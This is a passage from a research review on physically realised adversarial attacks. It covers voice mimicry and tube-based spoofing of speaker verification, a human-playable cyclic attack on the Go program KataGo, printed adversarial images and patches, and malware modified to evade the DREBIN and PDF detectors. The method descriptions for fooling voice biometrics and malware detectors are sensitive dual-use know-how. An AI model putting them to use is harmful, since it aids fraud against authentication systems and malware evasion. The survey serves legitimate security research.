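In the recordings, most attackers moved their speaking rate towards the target's, but pitch and formants changed little. Their formants got closer to the target's in 14 of 24 cases, about what chance would produce. Both recognition systems relied on the spectrum, so speaking faster or slower would have had little effect on the score. González Hautamäki, Kinnunen and colleagues (2013) point out in *I-vectors meet imitators* that even professional mimicry tends to exaggerate melody, mannerisms and choice of words.

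Mimicry worked little better on human listeners. Vestman and colleagues had 225 people rate how similar pairs of recordings sounded, using only the Finnish targets. On average, mimicry did not make the attackers sound more like their targets, although two of them got higher ratings. It did make the attackers sound a little less like themselves.

Differences in recording conditions could also have lowered the scores, since the attackers read aloud in a quiet laboratory and the celebrities spoke in interviews and speeches. To check this, Vestman and colleagues compared scores for pairs of different speakers within VoxCeleb with scores for pairs of one VoxCeleb speaker and one laboratory speaker. For Finnish targets, the two distributions overlapped almost perfectly, so the recording conditions don't seem to have put the attackers at a disadvantage against those targets.

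The result applies to amateurs who practised for one session without feedback. Vestman and colleagues left out feedback because a person can't tell from a low score what to do with their tongue or throat. The typing and treadmill experiments suggest that specific instructions could have helped, at least with features a person can control.

Earlier results were also more favorable to the attacker. Vestman and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2004 experiment by Lau, Wagner and Tran, in which two amateurs substantially raised the false acceptance rate (FAR) for the speakers whose voices were closest to their own. But those amateurs could try the target system many times, and it used older technology. The mimic's training may also matter. According to IDM's *Voice impersonators can fool speech recognition systems*, two professionals who mimicked eight Finnish public figures fooled both automatic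 systems and listeners with some of the voices.

### Speaking through a tube

Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2023), in *Tubes Among Us*, changed the voice's spectrum by having the attacker speak normally through a tube. The tube strengthens and weakens particular frequencies, much as the throat and mouth do.

The air in a tube resonates at frequencies that depend mainly on its length. In the simplest model, with both ends open, they are

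fₙ = n · c / (2L), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. A 40-centimetre tube has its first three resonances at about 430, 860 and 1,290 hertz, and a tube half as long has its first at about 860. These frequencies are in the range of the formants, which the amateur mimics had hardly managed to change. A real tube differs somewhat from the formula, because its width matters too and the speaker's mouth partly closes one end.

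A filter multiplies the strength of each frequency f in the speech by a fixed amount:

Y(f) = H(f) · X(f)

Here X is the spectrum of the natural voice, Y is the spectrum after the tube, and H describes the tube. H doesn't depend on the words spoken, so an attacker can estimate it once and apply it in software to recordings of their own voice. By playing the filtered recordings to the recognition system, the attacker can predict whom it will mistake them for when they speak through the real tube.

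The target sample in this attack is the filtered recording. Nobody has to imitate it consciously, but the sound produced through the tube will still differ from it, because the attacker's voice won't exactly match the earlier recording and the model of the tube may be wrong.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the first source by passing speech from a standard dataset through real tubes. On average, the system recognised the predicted person only 48% of the time. *Tubes Among Us* also reports 61%, but that is the result for the best tube. No live speaker took part, so the errors must have come from the simulation of the tube or from the playback and recording.

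They then had 14 people speak through tubes. Of the successes the simulation predicted, 61.61% also occurred in the live trials. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but the second does not suggest that live speakers made the predictions much less reliable. Much of the gap between simulation and reality therefore seems to come from the physical set-up rather than the speaker. The mouse study had no such measurement.

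The 61.61% is the share of predicted successes that worked in practice, not the share of all attempts. Suppose an attacker considers 100 combinations of tube and victim, and the simulation predicts that 20 will work. About 12 of those 20 would work in practice. An attacker who followed the predictions would therefore succeed about 62% of the time, while one who tried combinations at random would succeed about 12% of the time, or more if the simulation missed some that work. If the attacker is targeting one particular victim, the method helps only when some available tube produces a match with that person, and there may not be one because a tube has few properties to adjust.

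Without a tube, mimicry succeeded in 14 of 225 tries, or 6.22%. This supports Vestman and colleagues' conclusion that untrained mimicry is a weak attack, and suggests that the tube made a large difference. The size of that difference is uncertain because the 61.61% success rate with a tube is based only on tries that the simulation had picked out, while the 6.22% rate includes every try.

The tube attack also needs scores from the recognition system, which a bank would have little reason to reveal. An attacker could use a substitute system, as Vestman and colleagues did. Their substitute's rankings of voices by similarity also held on the attacked system, but an exact match with one victim may be harder to predict than which of three voices is closest. The tube tests took place in a laboratory chamber, so echoes or background noise elsewhere could reduce the success rate.

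### Detectors of synthetic and replayed speech

Voice systems often add a second model that tries to tell live speech from fake speech by looking for traces of how the sound was made. *Spectro-Temporal Modulation Representation Framework for Human-Imitated Speech Detection* (Zaman and Unoki, 2026) lists traces of synthesis, including overly smooth spectra, too little fine variation in melody and rhythm, and distorted timing. A replayed recording has passed through a microphone twice and a loudspeaker once, and each pass can leave traces, as can the echo of the room where the original was recorded.

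Speech through a tube has neither kind of trace, because a living person produces it and the system's microphone records it once. Without retraining, the detectors that Ahmed and colleagues tested accepted between 77% and 99% of the tube speech as genuine. This was correct in the sense that a person was speaking, but the recognition system identified that person as someone else. The detectors had not been trained on live speakers who alter their voices.

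If the two models' errors were independent, about 47% to 61% of the predicted successes would get past both. So even a detector that catches every recording and synthetic voice could give little protection against these attacks.

However, speech through the tube sounds unnatural, and the recognition system matched it with lower confidence than it does the real speakers' voices. A stricter threshold should therefore stop some attacks, but also some real users with a cold or a bad line. A detector could use the tube's regularly spaced resonances, but it would have to be tested on tube sizes that were not in its training data, because it might only have learned to recognise a few particular tubes.

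Imitation without a device gives a detector fewer cues. Zaman and Unoki argue that imitated speech is harder to detect than synthetic speech, and that existing detectors tend to do poorly on it. They propose analyzing how the energy in 64 frequency bands changes over time and from band to band. Their method divides the speech into one-second windows that overlap by half, so that averaging over the whole recording doesn't hide brief irregularities. They report that this windowed version distinguished imitations from genuine speech better than human listeners did.

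This result is compatible with the finding that mimicry is a weak attack, because the two studies measure different things. An imitation can be hard to detect but still have an embedding far from the victim's, in which case a verification system would reject it without any detector. Detection matters mainly for the few imitators who score above the verification threshold, so it would be more useful to know how many of those a detector catches.

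### What the standard tests cover in 2025 and 2026

Most recent research on fake speech concerns speech produced by machines. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges with shared datasets, began in 2015 with synthetic speech and later added replayed recordings, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, adds adversarial attacks.

Its test set has 680,774 recordings, of which 542,086 are fake, and 737 speakers who do not appear in the training data, according to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026). *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) describes all sixteen attacks in it as text-to-speech, voice conversion or adversarial attacks, so none involves a person imitating somebody or speaking through an object. Zaman and Unoki say that benchmarks underrepresent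 human imitation and that the existing datasets are small.

ASVspoof 5 compresses and decompresses its computer-generated audio samples, as a phone line or a file format would. This tests whether an attack survives transmission, but it does not include the variation between one human attempt and the next.

Attackers who use software can now aim at the recognition system and the detector together. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes attacks that start from a synthetic voice x and search for a small change δ that minimises

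L₁(x + δ) + λ · L₂(x + δ)

L₁ is low when the recognition system accepts the voice as the victim's, L₂ is low when the detector accepts it as live, and λ sets the balance between them. An attacker could in principle choose a tube in the same way, by simulating its effect on both models. The attacker would have far fewer options to search, but a person could carry out the resulting attack.

Other attacks don't need a recording of the victim. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) distinguishes attacks that rely on the victim's voice or related information (human mimicry, replay and voice morphing) from attacks that use the scores or decisions a system returns. The tube attack doesn't clearly belong to either group, because the attacker uses the scores to choose the tube but a person produces the speech.

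With Android 8.1, Google (2018) introduced two rates for deliberate attacks, alongside the ordinary error rates. Android's documentation defines the spoof acceptance rate as how often a system accepts a recording of the user, and the imposter acceptance rate as how often it accepts somebody mimicking the user, for instance by copying their tone and accent. Android requires independent laboratories to test the spoof acceptance rate, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*.

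An imposter acceptance rate depends heavily on who does the mimicking and what help they have. A laboratory that tests a system with six amateur mimics might report a rate close to zero, even if a professional, or someone with a suitable tube, could fool the same system.

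## A Go strategy found by a program and played by a person

A Go player can put a stone exactly where they want it, unlike someone mimicking a voice, who never produces exactly the sound they intend. But the player has to reproduce a strategy rather than a recorded signal, which is still difficult because the strategy can run to more than a hundred moves and the opponent replies differently each time.

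In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Training an opponent for one program

An adversarial policy is a player that has learned to beat one particular opponent, even if it plays badly against everyone else. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained two of them against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and KataGo can also search through possible continuations before each move. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions it examines in that search. Wang and colleagues estimate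 that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

They gave the attacker grey-box access, meaning that it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The attacker's own network started out random and learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, first early and weak versions, then stronger ones, then versions with more search. It also searched differently from an ordinary Go program. In simplified form:

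- Ordinary search picks the move with the best outcome if the opponent replies as well as possible.
- The attacker's search picks the move with the best average outcome over the replies that KataGo's network would make.

Suppose a trap move loses the game for the attacker if the opponent answers correctly, but KataGo's network answers wrongly 95% of the time. Ordinary search rates the move as worthless, while the attacker's search gives it a 95% chance of winning.

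The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to stop this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched version and got a second attacker with a completely different strategy.

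### The loop that KataGo misjudges

The second attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a loop, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo could usually save the loop by capturing the small group inside it, but it often plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the whole loop. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

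In one analysed game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker started the inner group at move 20 and began surrounding the loop at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the loop until move 189, with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might have found. In many games, its estimate stayed above 99% until just before the capture.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

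| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched version | 1,048 | 100 |
| 4,096, patched version | 1,052 | 95.7 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a better move in five positions where it had made a losing mistake, but it chose a losing move in all five.

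The attacker itself is a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server.

### A person plays the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, studied records of the attacker's games and then tried the strategy himself. According to *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, he played without help from a program.

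| Opponent | Handicap given to the program | Pelrine's results |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a bot that uses a customised KataGo | none | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | 3, 5 and 9 stones | won every game |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | none | won 6 of 9 |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | none | won the game listed |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | none | won the game listed |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot then available on the server, and its operators had no connection with the researchers. In the one game that Pelrine lost to it, he still captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The nine-stone handicap let the bot start with nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

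Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, a small sample, so his long-run win rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. We also can't tell from the two wins at 100,000 visits how many attempts they took. But other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero and three more programs, so it doesn't depend on one player's talent. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, Pelrine considered the method neither trivial nor very difficult to learn.

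### Copying the idea instead of the moves

Memorising one of the attacker's games would not have worked. Even if KataGo had a 90% chance of repeating each reply, it would have about a 0.003% chance of repeating 100 in a row. After the first different reply, the rest of the memorised game might make no sense.

Pelrine copied the plan instead, which let him choose individual moves to suit the position. He set up an inner group, got the program to surround it, then surrounded the resulting loop and secured the capture before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

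Counting how many moves or stones differ from the original would therefore be a poor measure of how well he copied the attack, because a copy can differ in dozens of stones and still work, or fail because of a single stone in the wrong place. In a later experiment, reported in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a position with a loop on a small board. Black was winning, but the program they tested gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the program correctly gave White only 1.7%.

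The player can also leave a margin for error, much as a forger of mouse movements can aim deep inside the acceptance region. The margin is the number of moves between the program's last chance to escape and the capture. The longer this delay, the further ahead the program has to search to detect the danger. Wang and colleagues found that the delay averaged 6.4 moves in 25 of their attacker's wins against modest search, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins against ten million visits. A person can lengthen the delay by giving the stones that surround the loop plenty of liberties, as Pelrine did in later games.

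Against an unfamiliar opponent, Leela Zero, Pelrine may have done better than the attacking program he learned from. He won 6 of 9 games, while the program won only 8 of 132. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits against the program and only 4,096 against Pelrine. But the program was still predicting KataGo's replies, which were often wrong for Leela Zero, whereas Pelrine could respond to his opponent's actual moves.

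### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding positions from the cyclic attack to its training in December 2022. At first, only 0.08% of its practice games started from such positions. By May 2023, this had nearly stopped the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search and in all 50 test games with 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

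Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. With at least 16 visits, the defended program usually beat the attackers it had already trained against, and with 256 visits it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest one. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which they suspected made large loops hard to recognise, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

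None of the defences held up against newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | New attacker's strategy | Wins with less search (%) | Wins at 65,536 visits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65 (4,096 visits) | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 91 (512 visits) | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 75 (4,096 visits) | 56 |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | cyclic | 59 (4,096 visits) | 42 |
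| After nine rounds, two separate attackers | cyclic | 81 and 91 (512 visits) | – |
| Transformer | cyclic | – | 78 |

The nine rounds gave some protection. The two separate attackers won only 4% and 5% of games when the program had 4,096 visits, so they depended on the program's search being limited. Only the last attacker in the series remained effective when the program searched heavily, and training it took about a quarter as much computing as training the defended program.

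The transformer result suggests that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a convolutional network in the same way, and the attacker built for the transformer also beat it. Both networks became more vulnerable as they got stronger. The researchers suspect self-play, the usual way to train such programs, because a program that practises only against itself may rarely meet positions that expose the mistake.

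### Variants of the old attack and a new one

Most of these failures involve the same mistake. The new cyclic attackers differ from the original in the size and position of the loop, or in the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can still defend by capturing the inner group in time. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer also describes the attacks on the transformer and one of those on the nine-round program as cyclic. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of loop without learning what makes a loop dangerous.

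One of the two separate attackers against the nine-round program is especially strong evidence of this. Its training started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy, and it had no access to the versions of KataGo from earlier rounds. It still learned a cyclic attack. If the nine rounds had removed the general weakness, the new attacker should have needed a different kind of attack.

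In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. It is less surprising that a defence trained on loops fails against this new trick. The gift attack is also less dangerous, because its win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits.

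Qin and colleagues described only one round of adversarial training for their mouse authenticators, which left open whether more rounds would have worked. The Go results suggest that even nine rounds may not be enough, though a game and a login system are too different for these results to settle the question. Every move in the Go tests went straight from one program to another, so the results also show that a defence can fail against a new attacker even when there is no copying error.

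### Did the defences make the attack harder for a person?

Pelrine also tried to copy the new attacks, and the results varied much more than the attacking programs' win rates did. The results are on two pages of the researchers' website, *Positional adversarial training* and *Vision transformer*.

| Attack | Program under attack | Result for Pelrine |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | won at 1 visit; several tries at 256 and 512 visits failed |
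| Cyclic, with an intricate inner shape | KataGo, December 2023 | won at 512 visits after more than 20 tries |
| Cyclic, with a bigger loop | KataGo, December 2023 | won at 4,096 visits on the third try |
| Cyclic | Transformer | won at 65,536 visits |

The gift attack is hard to copy because KataGo must rate the area around the gift as important enough to play there, but not search it thoroughly enough to find the consequences. The attacking program can achieve this balance at 512 visits, but Pelrine couldn't. He easily reproduced the visible part of the attack by setting up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones.

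The intricate cyclic attack was difficult too. He finally won by departing from the program's version of it. At the decisive moment he also threatened to capture other valuable stones, which the attacking program doesn't seem to do. KataGo had to respond to two threats at once and lost its loop of stones.

The bigger loop seems to have been much easier, though the difference may instead come from practice. Pelrine won with the intricate attack in May 2024 and with the bigger loop in July, when he had more experience. Even so, a person who can choose which attack to copy will presumably pick the one that leaves the most room for error, like the mouse attacker who prefers a movement with wide tolerances.

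Training on cyclic positions may therefore have hindered the person more than the program. Before that training, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo. Afterwards, he needed more than 20 tries to win once with his attack. When a program played the same attack, it beat the same network 65% of the time, with the network using eight times as much search. This would be the opposite of the claim that defences built for direct attacks fail when a person has to perform the attack. But the evidence is weak because one person made all the human attempts, and the opponents, search settings and attacks were not matched.

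### Newer Go programs

The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026 resist the attack. The training positions probably stop many known versions of it. But each time the researchers trained a new attacker against a stronger KataGo, they found another version that worked, and nothing in the results suggests that they had found them all.

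Changing the architecture might still reduce the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that combining convolutional and transformer layers cut a cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a large improvement, but it was measured against an existing attacker. The pure transformer looked even safer against the original attacker, which had a 2.5% success rate, before Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against it.

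### Correcting course during the attack

A Go player sees the opponent's reply before choosing the next move, so mistakes in copying a strategy are easier to repair than mistakes in copying a signal. Suppose an attack takes 120 moves and the player has a 2% chance of a serious mistake on each. The attack works about 9% of the time if no mistake can be repaired, and about 79% of the time if the player can repair nine out of ten.

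Someone forging a mouse movement or a swipe has a second or two and mostly can't correct mistakes. The typing imitators improved through feedback, but they got it between attempts, so it could only help with the next one. A login system also doesn't respond to each part of a gesture in a way that shows the attacker what to do next.

Go players can also practise against a copy of the program as often as they like. Pelrine lost only time on his 20-odd tries, while NIST's limit on consecutive failures would soon slow down someone attacking a login system. Continuous authentication is somewhat more like Go, because an intruder has minutes to change how they move, but they would need some sign of how the system was scoring them.

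## Defences trained on direct perturbations and tested on printed objects and working malware

Neither the mouse study nor the Go experiments made a controlled comparison between direct attacks and attacks that somebody had to carry out. Research on image recognition and malware comes closer to such a comparison. An altered image may have to fool the classifier after being printed and photographed, and altered malware has to keep working as a program.

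### Photographs of printed images

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images and photographed the pages to test whether the photographs still fooled Inception v3, a neural network that recognises everyday objects. They used an office printer and a phone camera in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance.

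Three methods were used to alter the images, each changing every colour value by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 255. The fast method, also called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), makes the whole change in one step. The basic iterative method takes many small steps away from the correct answer. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the answer to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

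They then calculated a destruction rate, counting only images whose originals the network classified correctly:

d = (altered images that fool the network as files but not as photographs) / (altered images that fool the network as files)

The table gives destruction rates in percent. The last column covers only images whose altered files the network misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the kind a careful attacker might pick.

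| Method | ε | Random images | Confident mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Fast | 2 | 61.1 | 49.5 |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 71.7 | 80.8 |
| Least likely class | 16 | 72.2 | 87.5 |
| Least likely class | 2 | 82.1 | 93.1 |

The fast method's crude changes survived best. The iterative methods find finer changes, which work better when fed directly to the model but are easier to destroy. In separate tests on digital images, blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect.

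Choosing images that the model misclassified with high confidence helped the fast method but hurt the two iterative methods. This complicates the earlier advice to aim deep inside the acceptance region. An imperfect copy is more likely to work when its target is far from the boundary, but a high score doesn't guarantee distance, because the score can rise steeply just past the boundary. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that the iterative methods reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that don't survive printing. An attacker who chose the highest-scoring mouse movement could likewise pick one too close to the boundary to copy reliably.

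Destruction rates also leave out the new errors that photography causes. With the fast method at ε = 16, photography destroyed an eighth of the successful attacks, yet the network's accuracy on the altered images barely changed, from 36.3% as files to 36.4% as photographs. Photography must therefore have made the network misclassify about as many images that it had previously classified correctly.

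### Building the distortion into the attack

Kurakin and colleagues made no allowance for the printer or the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included such distortions in the search itself. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

E [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · D(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here E is the average over random distortions t, such as rotation, lighting and camera noise. P is the probability the network gives to the attacker's chosen answer y, and D measures the visible difference in colour from the original x. A larger λ makes the change less noticeable.

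At each step, the program draws several distortions, works out how to improve the attack under each, and averages the results. Changes that help from most angles build up over many steps, while those that help from one angle but hurt from another cancel out.

The same method works for solid objects if x is the colour pattern on the surface and t draws the object from a random viewpoint. For a given viewpoint, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of points on the pattern plus a constant. The program can therefore calculate how changing the pattern would change the network's answer.

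In simulation, the network assigned the attacker's chosen class to 96.4% of distorted flat images and 83.4% of views of solid objects. Athalye and colleagues then had two of the objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16 and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

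The simulated distortions were realistic enough to produce working objects, although two objects are a small sample. Qin and colleagues' training with random noise is based on the same idea but was not checked in this way.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the printing experiment with six images and limits of 2 to 16 on the change to each colour value, and uses the real distortion during the search. At each step, the attack computes its loss from the network's output on the photograph of the printed image. It then adjusts the digital image as though printing and photographing had left it unchanged, a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. The ordinary attacks failed after printing, but with the estimator the network's accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases.

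Those images did poorly as attacks when the network received the digital files. A target can therefore succeed when photographed even if its digital file fails, as in the earlier example of a target just outside the accepted interval.

Copying error thus weakened attackers who ignored it far more than attackers who planned for it. However, Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger change to the object to work under a wider range of distortions. This matters for defences trained only on very small changes.

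### Glasses, stickers and patches

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested two standard defences against attacks that cover part of an object. The attacks add a pattern to eyeglass frames, put stickers on a stop sign, or place a square patch somewhere in the image.

One defence was adversarial training, with new attacks generated as the model learned, each of which could change any pixel only slightly. The other was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the image 1,000 times, classifies each noisy version and returns the most common answer. As a result, small changes to the image rarely change the answer.

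Both defences worked in the setting they were built for. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8, the undefended face classifier got every image wrong, while the best adversarially trained version got 74% right. For traffic signs, adversarial training raised accuracy from 25% to 87%. The mouse study did not include such a test.

The same defences did much worse against the glasses, whose frames covered 6.5% of each picture. The best adversarially trained network got fewer than 40% of faces right under strong attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered faces had already fallen below 70%. Smoothing often left accuracy close to zero.

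Wu and colleagues then trained the network on images partly covered by a rectangle instead of images with small changes. Their program slid a grey rectangle across each image to find where it most disrupted classification, then searched for the most disruptive pattern to put inside it. The rectangles covered about 10% of each face image and 5% of each traffic sign image.

The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each network still classified correctly, with the settings Wu and colleagues selected as best for each defence.

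| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Smoothing | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on stop signs | 25 | 43 | 63 | 91 |
| Patch over 10% of a face image | 41 | 34 | 36 | 98 |
| Patch over 20% of a face image | 10 | 24 | 25 | 81 |
| Patch over 25% of a face image | 6 | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Patch over 10% of a sign image | 59 | 70 | 68 | 88 |
| Patch over 20% of a sign image | 33 | 51 | 49 | 72 |

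Standard adversarial training helped somewhat in most tests, but it could also lower accuracy. With a patch over 5% of a face image, the undefended network was right 81% of the time, while no adversarially trained network was right more than 57% of the time.

Rectangle training was much better, but the version in the first row lowered accuracy on unattacked traffic signs from 98.7% to 92.5%. The stop-sign results come from only 40 signs, so the improvement from 25% to 43% is a difference of seven signs.

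### Why many small changes can't stand in for one large one

Suppose a defender trains a network to tolerate any change of up to 8 in every pixel. A pair of glasses changes only the pixels in the frames, but it can change them by 100 or 200, far more than any change used in training. The overall change is also larger, since changing 6.5% of the pixels by 128 gives about four times the Euclidean distance of changing all of them by 8.

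Raising the limit on how much every pixel can change doesn't solve the problem. If each pixel could change by half the full range, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no network could identify the original. Much smaller limits already reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues gradually raised the training limit to 32, accuracy on unaltered traffic signs fell to 66%.

A rectangle can contain any colours but leaves 90% of the image untouched, so the network can still learn the correct answer if it learns not to depend too heavily on any one area. The protection weakened against larger patches, and accuracy fell to 24% when they covered a quarter of the face image, more than twice the area used in training.

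In this study, Wu and colleagues added the glasses and stickers to digital images instead of using physical ones, so the experiments test the size and shape of the change but not the effect of reproducing it imperfectly. They argue that real attacks would be weaker because they also have to survive changes in viewpoint. That is probably right, although photography can cause mistakes without any attack. Printing and photographing one group of Kurakin's unaltered images reduced accuracy from 85% to 80%.

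### Malware that has to keep working

A malware detector usually receives the attacker's file unchanged, without the errors that a shaky hand or a poor photograph can introduce with a printed object. But the attacker still can't freely choose the list of features that the detector extracts from the file, because a program can rarely turn an arbitrary list of features back into a working file.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a formal account of this difficulty. Write φ for the calculation that turns a file z into features x. The attacker wants to change the features by δ and makes a series of edits T to the file, but the result is

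φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the file has to remain valid and convincing. For example, to add a call to a phone function, the attacker may also have to add the function's inputs and the code libraries it depends on. The detector may count these additions as features.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app that scores above zero. A malicious app scores 1.2. Adding one piece of borrowed code would introduce a feature with a weight of −1.5, enough by itself to hide the app, but the libraries the code needs add 0.5, so the app scores 0.2 and is still flagged. If the attacker instead uses a piece whose main feature has a weight of only −1.0, its side effects add another −0.4, so the app scores −0.2 and evades detection.

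Side effects therefore resemble copying error, because they make the result differ from what the attacker planned and can help or hurt the attack. Unlike copying error, they don't vary from try to try. The attacker can also build the file, measure its features and discard it if the side effects are bad, whereas someone forging a swipe usually learns of copying errors only after the system has recorded it.

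Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a detector of Android malware. They cut pieces of working code from harmless apps, tested each in a nearly empty app to estimate its side effects, and kept those that made an app look more harmless overall. They then added pieces to malicious apps until the detector classified the apps as harmless. They put the borrowed code behind conditions that were never true, so it would not run and the malware would behave as before.

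They also attacked a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Every app they successfully built got past both detectors, excluding apps on which their software crashed. The attacks on the hardened version changed more features, but the finished apps were much the same by measures such as size. One piece of borrowed code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

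Network attacks have similar side effects, because changing a packet to alter one feature can alter others. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that published studies of such attacks had not checked whether the altered traffic still did any harm. Without that check, a study can overestimate what a real attacker could achieve.

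### PDF detectors that simple training did protect

Training a detector on changes made directly to feature values, without producing real files, can still protect against working malware. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this on four detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. SL2013 and Hidost use a file's structure (which objects it contains and how they connect). The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses content and details such as keywords and file size. One version uses the measured values, and the other uses only whether each value is zero.

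The real attack, EvadeML, repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF. It runs the result in an isolated test environment to make sure that it still does harm. Tong and colleagues compared three ways of retraining the detectors:

- Feature training uses simulated attacks that can change any feature, with a penalty for larger changes.
- Restricted feature training does the same but leaves alone the features that the malware needs in order to work.
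- EvadeML training uses actual PDFs that EvadeML has produced.

The table shows the percentage of 100 other malicious files for which EvadeML failed to find a version that got past the detector.

| Detector | No retraining | Feature training | Restricted feature training | EvadeML training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, measured values | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
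| PDFRate, zero or not | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

Feature training was inadequate for the structural detectors but completely successful for PDFRate with measured values, where it did slightly better than training on the real attack. In the last row, recording only whether each value was zero stopped EvadeML without any retraining.

The restriction probably helps because it removes impossible attacks from the training data. Tong and colleagues call the protected features "conserved features" and found only eight among the roughly 6,000 features in SL2013. A simulated attacker who can change them may delete the code that makes a PDF dangerous. The detector is then trained to treat a list of features as malware even though it could equally belong to a harmless document.

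Qin and colleagues worried about this conflict between labels in mouse authentication. The detectors' results on ordinary files fit the explanation, since restricted training lowered their accuracy less than unrestricted training did.

Training on EvadeML's real files gave excellent protection against EvadeML, but in most cases none against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. The detectors with restricted feature training stopped MalGAN every time. MalGAN's outputs were lists of features rather than finished PDFs, which may have favoured the detectors trained on such lists.

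Tong and colleagues found the same pattern with real files. In one attack, they rewrote crucial names inside each PDF as number codes, so that PDFRate no longer recognised the names. The version trained on EvadeML caught only 30% of these files, while the version with feature training caught all of them. Realistic training samples are therefore not necessarily better, since they may cover only one attacker's methods.

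### Different answers for text, network traffic and malware

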